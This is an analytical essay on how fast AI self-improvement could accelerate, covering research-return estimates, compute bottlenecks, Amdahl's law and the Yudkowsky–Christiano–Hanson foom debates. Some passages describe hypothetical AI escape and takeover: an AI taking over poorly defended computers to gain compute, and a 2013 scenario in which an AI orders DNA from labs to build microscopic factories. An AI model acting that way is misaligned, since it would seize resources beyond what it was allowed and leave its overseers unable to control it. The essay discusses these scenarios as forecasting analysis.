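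The actual gain is probably smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, since people tend to overstate such gains and engineering is only part of research. Meeting the condition throughout the period would have required roughly a tenfold gain. However, they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an acceleration could still come soon even if the condition was not met over the past two years.

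### Feedback between fields of research

Software progress could accelerate even with an r below 1 if advances in other fields also speed it up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth equation to a network of research fields. In its model, for instance, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

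Fields that would slow down alone can accelerate together. For example, suppose λ−β is −0.2 for both software and chips, so that each doubling in a field cuts that field's growth rate by 13%. Suppose also that each doubling in one field speeds up research in the other by 23%. After both have doubled, each grows 0.87 × 1.23 = 1.07 times as fast as before, so each pair of doublings takes less time than the last.

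In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields. The model reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the process but do not prevent this outcome if AI takes them over quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, which assumes that no essential part of research stays out of AI's reach for long.

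The additional loops make an acceleration more likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Past returns to hardware research support that ordering. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that r was about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they warn that both may be too high. But a pass through the hardware loops also takes the longest, so they are the least able to produce a takeoff lasting weeks.

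### What an r above 1 leaves open

An estimate of r measures the returns to research over a past period, and those returns could change during the takeoff. Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually reach zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on. They guess that the limit lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research, measured by the computing power needed for training.

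AI systems might also use up many of the easy improvements before they can do all the research, which would leave r lower when full automation arrives. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early, because r will have had less time to fall.

Returns can also worsen because AI is good at only some of the research. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would make training about 1.8 times as efficient, and eliminating its cost would only double efficiency. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI helps most where it can easily check whether a change has worked.

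The value of λ could change too. Historical estimates come from a time when the number of researchers grew by a few-fold a year at most, and AI could increase it far faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find changes, make them and test them, probably several times. Better simulations and better team coordination raise the limit, but developing them also takes research.

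What happens then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, full automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

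In Trammell's model, an r below 1 rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 does not guarantee one. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

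The value of r also depends on how researchers score progress. Suppose software efficiency doubles 0.8 times each time research effort doubles. Then r is 0.8, and progress on fixed compute would fade. If researchers instead score software by the square of its efficiency, the same progress counts as 1.6 doublings, so r is 1.6. The threshold also rises, from 1 to 2, because doubling this score no longer doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Progress would therefore still fade, even though r is now above 1.

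The estimates based on image recognition have a practical version of this problem. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment, from 1.4 to 2.8, depends on how many doublings of useful research labour come from each doubling of training efficiency, and nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem, because changing the scale of capability raises one of their three quantities and lowers another by the same factor. But they still need to know how much a more capable model adds to research, and they have almost no direct evidence on that.

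Intelligence is even harder to score because researchers do not agree on what to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly the same number of points each time training compute grows tenfold. Exponential growth in efficiency therefore appears on the index as a straight line, and observers could describe the same progress as either steady or explosive.

An acceleration might also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate in fields where it can easily check its answers, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole range of human work. Other abilities might depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. Algorithms could then double in efficiency faster and faster while AI's contribution to the economy grew at an ordinary pace.

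## What compute, experiments and human decisions do to the speed

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI can do expert-level AI research, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least a million top researchers on the chips it has today. This assumes that such systems cost about as much to run as current ones. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but a workforce hundreds of times larger would not necessarily make progress hundreds of times as fast, because researchers also wait for free chips, experimental results, new data and approval for the next step.

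### Amdahl's law

When only part of a job gets faster, the slow part soon takes up most of the time. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the original time that went on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

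Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days and is only about 9 times as fast. If AI can do 99 days' worth at that speed, the project takes 1.99 days and is about 50 times as fast.

The table applies the formula to a takeoff that needs ten years of progress at the old human pace. The ten years are only an illustration.

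| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Time for ten years of progress | Time if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 9× | 13 months | 1 year |
| 99% | 50× | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 91× | 6 weeks | 4 days |

The whole takeoff could fit into a week only if the steps that don't speed up took less than 0.2% of the original time.

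Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. They might replace a slow experiment with a quick one or drop it. They can also take on more projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to teams of AI agents, with human judgement as the part that does not speed up. In its model, extra agents cannot make a novel project much quicker, but they let people get through more routine work in the same time.

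### Whether better thinking can replace computing power

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research rises sharply while the stock of chips stays about the same. How much progress speeds up then depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula combines research compute, K, and research labour, L, into total research effort, F:

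F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so as L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero and effort levels off at a ceiling that depends on K.

Tom Davidson worked out these ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, giving both inputs equal weight at the start.

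| σ | Most that unlimited researchers could speed up progress | Time for a year's progress at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2× | 6 months |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2 months |
| 0.83 | 30× | 12 days |
| 0.87 | 100× | 4 days |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No minimum |

Davidson found estimates of σ from 0.45 to 0.87 for other parts of the economy. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research and thinks σ is more likely to be between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion after a few tenfold gains. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%.

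*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ directly, using data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the companies' response should show how readily they replace staff with computing power. They bought far more computing power per employee, and the estimated σ was 2.58, which makes computing power and staff strong substitutes.

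But a bigger frontier model may need bigger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments near the size of the largest training run instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept spending more of their money on computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

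The two results lead to very different conditions for an explosion. In terms of the growth equation in the previous section:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra researchers count for less. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. On that figure, r would have to exceed 3, and their central estimates are all lower.
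- If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Their data cannot show which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the frontier-experiment result could be very inaccurate.

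### Whether small experiments are good enough

Better software can let the same chips run more useful experiments as well as more AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both, neither holds the other back. Better software does not ease the limit on experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because experiments there have to match the frontier training run, whose effective size also grows as algorithms improve. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

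Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which suggests that many improvements give their full benefit only in large runs. An AI that found such methods on fixed hardware might lack the computing power to benefit from them. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs because those were the runs they were planning. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

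History also counts against the idea that raw compute sets a hard limit on the speed of progress. Over about 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew perhaps 100-million-fold, while human research labour grew a few thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now be so short of researchers that more chips would be nearly useless to them, yet they keep buying chips. Davidson accepted this objection to the simple model. The objection is weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because companies have made those experiments larger as their supply of chips has grown.

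A better researcher can also learn more from the same amount of computing by choosing more informative experiments, predicting some results in advance and stopping failures early. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave an AI agent much more powerful chips for the same research tasks. An automated reviewer's score for its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experimental design was holding the agent back. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI learned more from a fixed amount of experimental computing when it spent longer thinking. Both results suggest that better AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips, though neither shows by how much.

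More thinking of the same quality may soon stop producing new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run.

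Ho and Whitfill suggest two tests to help resolve the dispute. One would randomly give researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. The other would measure how well methods from small training runs work in large ones, which is difficult because checking a method at frontier scale takes as much computing power as a frontier run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the first test cheaper by using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less.

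If thinking and near-frontier experiments are strict complements, millions of AI researchers would speed up progress very little, and a takeoff would take years while companies acquired more chips. At a σ of 0.83, ten years of progress would take at least four months. If thinking can fully replace chips, there is no such minimum, but the loop still takes time to speed up. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A takeoff lasting days would therefore need a much higher r or a very large initial jump in speed, as well as an ample supply of thinking.

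### Bottlenecks in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues represent AI research as a network of arrows. One arrow, for example, runs from algorithms to AI capabilities, and another runs from capabilities back to the discovery of better algorithms. An arrow's strength is the percentage change in the quantity at its end when the quantity at its start rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its arrows. In the basic model, progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops back to algorithmic improvement add up to more than 1.

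If AI agents can do only part of the research, or if there are too few experiments, further gains in AI capability add less and less to the rate of discovery, and the acceleration can stall.

The paper also checks in a second way whether each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds the 15% to research productivity that an acceleration needs. Older studies imply that one extra point has about the same effect as having 16–35% more AI researchers of the old quality. The effect on the whole research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those AI researchers. A company would reach the 15% threshold only if that share were at least half, and on the 16% estimate even the entire budget would barely be enough.

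No company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments, but OpenAI's use of research compute for coding agents has grown 100-fold, which suggests that the share is rising quickly. If thinking and experiments are complements, the share should eventually fall again, because companies will spend relatively less on thinking as it gets cheaper.

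Revenue from better AI can loosen these limits by paying for more chips and data, though the chips take time to build and install.

### Waiting for results, data and chips

Even with plenty of chips, an experiment takes time to run. Suppose a researcher spends four days designing an experiment and studying its results, and the experiment runs for one day. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast could do the researcher's part in about an hour, but the experiment would still take a day, so the cycle would take about 25 hours instead of five days. More researchers could work on other questions in the meantime. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, a series of ten would still take more than ten days.

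The AI could shorten the cycle to about two hours by finding an equally informative one-hour test. Full training runs are harder to shorten and may limit how short each pass can be.

Data can also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly have models generate their own attempts at a task and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and AI research itself gives fairly quick feedback. In biology, a model may have to wait for cells to grow or for a trial to finish. AI systems have an advantage over people here because every copy can learn from what the others have tried. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance, a human expert might see ten up close and an AI could study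 them all, but someone still has to run them.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, doubts that quick feedback leads to the right improvements. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at lowering a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together without making anything else worse. Lambert compares the current excitement to the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models that never changed his own job. He argues from experience rather than measurement, and he agrees that today's agents will do more than AutoML did.

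If software gains run out, further progress has to wait for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly two years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that adding computing power to a field is still much quicker than training more scientists. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, but only once. Local opposition may slow construction too. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

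### People who have to approve the next step

Lambert also expects people's ability to manage agents to limit what large numbers of them can do. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He thinks company leaders will keep deciding who gets the most expensive computing resources, since they are unlikely to let an AI use billions of dollars' worth as it likes.

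People are already providing less of this supervision. AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad direction from people in March 2026, and 26% by August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time at all and the rest went no faster, research would still be only about 1.35 times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about human bottlenecks in their 2021 debate. Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field of AI research, and might double it again six months later and again three months after that. Yudkowsky asked whether "the whole field" included the journal editors who approve papers, and whether foom (very rapid self-improvement) would be impossible if everything sped up except them. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the entire system, given whatever bottlenecks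 exist in practice. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a human gatekeeper became the main limit, the predicted doubling could never happen. Christiano agreed that he would have been wrong in that case.

Christiano's answer applies to journal editors, who hold up AI progress only if the next step has to wait for publication. A company can use its own discovery the day it makes it. But a manager who has to release the chips for a training run can delay it, because the run cannot start without them. A two-day review before every new model would also add two days to each round of self-improvement, however fast the AI worked.

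People can remove a limit of this kind much faster than they can build a chip factory. Christiano said in the same exchange that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so much of the acceleration that might have taken years could arrive at once.

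## Yudkowsky's foom model: why the change could take a month or an hour

Shortages of chips, experiments and human attention would stretch most takeoffs over months or years. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI could avoid these delays because it could make large gains by rewriting its own software and running it on existing computers. He made this argument in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, expanded it into a technical report in 2013, and defended it against Christiano in 2021.

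In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as a form of investment. A system uses its thinking to make its mind bigger, faster or better designed, then uses the extra thinking to make the next improvement. He calls the resulting gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

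Put together from the three sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI can use gains in its own ability to make further gains.
2. Those gains stay large well past the human level.
3. Self-improvement has a threshold. Below it, each round of improvements leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. Above it, each round leads to a larger one.
4. A small change in design, or a sudden increase in computing power, can carry an AI across the threshold.
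5. The rounds after that are short, because the AI works at machine speed and mainly changes its own code.
6. An AI therefore goes from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month, or possibly an hour.

Yudkowsky did not write his foom model as a numbered proof. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he warned readers not to assume that his view depends on any one of his scenarios.

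### Whether gains continue past the human level

Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns comes mostly from human evolution. If each improvement in our ancestors' brains had been ten times as hard as the last, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. On his dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. Brains also grew as their design improved, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, he argues, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy.

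Natural selection did this without foresight. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Yudkowsky expects engineers, who can plan ahead, to find most of the same steps easier.

The fossils are good evidence against a barrier between apes and humans, although selection for intelligence probably intensified over the period, so the later steps may have been harder than their dates suggest. They provide no direct evidence about intelligence above the human level. There, Yudkowsky argues from how poorly human brains suit much of what people now use them for. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people write programs with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. He also sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just past the human level. These arguments make a good case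 that there is room for improvement, but they don't settle how quickly further improvement gets harder, and the estimates of the returns parameter r are too close to 1 to settle it either.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation. For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

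In 2021, Yudkowsky used the comparison against Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Factors of 1.001 and 0.999 are almost the same, but over 1,000 generations the first multiplies the starting number by about 2.7, while the second shrinks it to about 37% of its size. Over 10,000 generations, the first gives a 22,000-fold increase and the second leaves almost nothing.

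The factor determines whether there is an explosion. How long the explosion takes depends on both the factor and the length of a generation. The table shows the time needed for a thousandfold increase.

| Factor per generation | Generations needed | If each takes a second | If each takes an hour | If each takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Never gets there | Never | Never | Never |
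| 1.001 | About 6,900 | 2 hours | 9 months | 1,700 years |
| 1.1 | About 73 | 73 seconds | 3 days | 18 years |
| 2 | About 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 2½ years |

The first artificial chain reaction showed how much the generation time matters. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago until k reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi's team to watch the reaction for 28 minutes and shut it down. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

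In self-improvement, changes to code correspond to the immediate neutrons, and new chip factories or laboratory instruments correspond to the delayed ones. A foom therefore requires the factor to exceed 1 even when only the quick improvements are counted.

Yudkowsky says he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and parts of the comparison suggest a more gradual change. Before the pile went critical, Fermi's neutron count rose and settled at a higher level each time the rod came out a little further. If neutrons keep arriving from outside and k is below 1, each one eventually accounts for 1/(1−k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If human researchers supply the improvements from outside, an AI just short of the threshold could already multiply their work many times over.

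Whether people would have time to notice depends on how quickly k rises. Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but pointed out that it came only an hour earlier. That hour reflects how quickly Fermi's team could move a rod. For AI, the corresponding time is how long developers, or the AI itself, would take to raise k from slightly below 1 to well above it, and the comparison with the pile provides no figure for that.

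*Hard Takeoff*, from the 2008 debate, has an earlier version of the threshold argument. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a loop of self-improvement should either peter out or go foom, because a moderate pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader replied that the compound-interest equation in the post allows any rate of growth, with no gap between slow and fast. Another reader, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff after declining to predict a takeoff's course in numbers.

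Yudkowsky answered that human timescales cover only a small part of the possible range, so one can call a takeoff at that speed unlikely without predicting its exact speed. In the same way, one can estimate the chance of an asteroid passing through a narrow region of space without predicting its exact path. But human timescales are not that small a part of the range. If a takeoff could last anything from one second to 100 years, and every tenfold range in between is equally likely, the chance that it lasts between one month and ten years is about a fifth. Phil also pointed out that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, so the process would start at a human pace.

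### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can carry a mind across a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same parts, but only people build nuclear power stations. Natural selection favored ancestors of ours who were good at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. The brains that could do those things could also learn metallurgy and nuclear physics, though nobody had been selected for understanding either. Natural selection can add only so many genes in the time available, so he concludes that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design made a great many fields learnable at once.

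Yudkowsky points out that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. If AI is similar, a system with 95% of the necessary ideas might have far less than 10% of the effect. A project might reach human generality by adding the last component to a system of little economic importance. Unlike evolution, it could then make the system's brain 100 times as large by using 100 times as many chips.

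Christiano replies, in the essay Yudkowsky was commenting on, that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select for usefulness. The one quality evolution selects for changes gradually, but others can change very rapidly. Engineers, by contrast, will be trying to make AI useful all along. If generality is so valuable, they will build a weak form as early as they can, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Christiano thinks this difference between evolution and engineering explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans better than the idea that intelligence is unlike all other technologies.

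Yudkowsky accepted that the path should look somewhat different when designers aim for generality, and that the first general AIs would very plausibly be less sophisticated than the first humans. But he argued that what a design can do does not depend on the designer's aims. Evolution showed that a small change in design can produce a large gain in capability, and engineers could find such a change too. He saw no reason why they should first find a system general enough to double the world economy in four years but unable to help build a better one. Even if they did, another company might find a better system within those four years.

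Yudkowsky's answer shows that a small design change can have very wide effects, so Christiano can't take smooth progress for granted, but it doesn't show that engineers will make such a change suddenly. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. In 2008, he had said that the chimpanzee comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold. Humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, so the difference between them might come from a long series of changes. By 2021, he was treating the comparison as a central example, alongside newer ones such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

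Much of the human advantage may also come from language, which lets knowledge build up across people and generations. Yudkowsky considers at length the objection that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than any later increase, in which case AI could not repeat the gain. He replies that humans are a young species and are unlikely to have crossed every important threshold. For example, they still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. His reply makes further thresholds plausible, but it doesn't show where the next one is or how large a jump it would bring.

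### Why each round might be short

An AI could copy its own code, change the copy and test it, which nobody can do with a brain. But in 2008 a reader of *Hard Takeoff*, luzr, suggested that a working AI's code would be fairly short and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. Today's language models fit that description, so many improvements would have to wait for further training.

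An AI could also copy what it has learned, whereas every human expert needs years of education. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1999 internet chess match between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. A team of AIs could have given every member the skill of its strongest player. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had read the team's online discussions during the match, which weakens the example.

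More hardware could shorten the rounds too. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on 1,000 processors that needs 50 years to make its planned improvements. It then rents more computers or takes over poorly defended ones. He suggests that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times as fast. That would still cut the 50 years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, which might push k above 1. But an increase that large requires the AI to start with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power it could reach, so a developer that already uses huge data centres has much less room for it.

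Machines might also think much faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. By Yudkowsky's calculation, about 21 hours would give it as much thinking time as the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing. He still expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

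Fast thinkers may still have to wait for slow equipment. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they depend more on their researchers' thinking than on their instruments. But telescopes and particle accelerators run whenever they can. By this test, AI research seems to depend more on its equipment, as astronomy does, because companies keep their chips busy around the clock.

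In his 2013 scenario for getting from software to physical power, the AI also has to wait. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the proteins they make to build microscopic factories. He says some of these laboratories deliver within 72 hours. For a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, that would feel like about 8,000 years, but it would still take three days. An estimate of an hour can therefore cover only the software part of a takeoff.

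Yudkowsky expects an AI to choose quick improvements over slow ones wherever it can. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if it can be repeated all year, which is far more than one that returns 100-fold in a year. This advantage lasts only as long as the small gains keep coming. He accepts that changes to code will reach a limit at some point, though he expects an AI to become very powerful first. The harness experiments are a reason for doubt, since much of their gain came from one-off repairs.

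### The month and the hour

In the 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but objected to the assumption that it would come years before. He wrote that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement "a month before there is AI that is great at self-improvement," or "possibly an hour before," and that the difference hardly mattered. This estimate doesn't include the time AI takes to become mediocre at self-improvement.

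Yudkowsky got the month from human history. Over the past 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to put together an AI, and 10,000 years is an eyeblink in evolutionary time. He doesn't explain how he converted 10,000 years into a month, and the result depends on the period used for comparison. Ten thousand years is 0.2% of the roughly five million years of hominid evolution, and 0.2% of the roughly 65 years of AI research up to 2021 is about seven weeks. Compared with the 600 million years since the first animal brains, 10,000 years corresponds to less than ten hours of AI research.

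The comparison has a deeper problem. The last 10,000 years were so eventful because culture took over from genes, and culture changes much faster. AI research has moved at the speed of human culture from the start, so the same proportions would apply only if replacing human researchers with AI researchers brought a similarly huge increase in speed, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

The other premises support an estimate that depends on the factor and on how long each round takes. If the factor is well above 1 for software changes alone, and each round takes an hour or less, a thousandfold improvement could take hours or days. If each round needs a three-month training run, not even one round can finish within a month. The evidence from evolution does not show which case is closer to the truth.

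In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He gave one reason to expect a shorter period: a slowly improving AI would not matter if a later project overtook it. This means that the fastest workable design determines how long the change takes, but it doesn't show that any design is fast enough to finish in a month.

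### Hanson's objection

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from 2008. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knows is that of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

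Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should be any different.

Yudkowsky's short answer is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks this helps to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software did not change the team's brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the work. Its rounds of work could therefore become much quicker, but it would still need the thousands of small insights. It might find them itself if, as Chan and colleagues estimate, one company could run the equivalent of a million top researchers. A single early AI on modest hardware would have more trouble finding them.

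Hanson also preferred to forecast from past changes in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. From these he predicted in 2008 that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double once every week to a month. This is much faster than the account of his view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests. Yudkowsky objected that such trends come from a world in which human brains did all the research. If chip speeds double every 18 months with human engineers, he saw no reason why engineers who think a million times as fast should also need 18 months.

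They also disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead. Hanson thought information now leaks too easily between competitors for one of them to dominate as early humans did. Yudkowsky replied that AIs might be too different to share improvements. If returns were high enough, a project seven days ahead could use that week to gain a decisive lead. Leaks therefore matter less in a faster takeoff, but Yudkowsky needs separate evidence that takeoff would be that fast.

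### Yudkowsky's position in 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. This could be true whether engineers built the AI gradually over ten years or it improved itself in an hour, so the claim does not depend on a foom.

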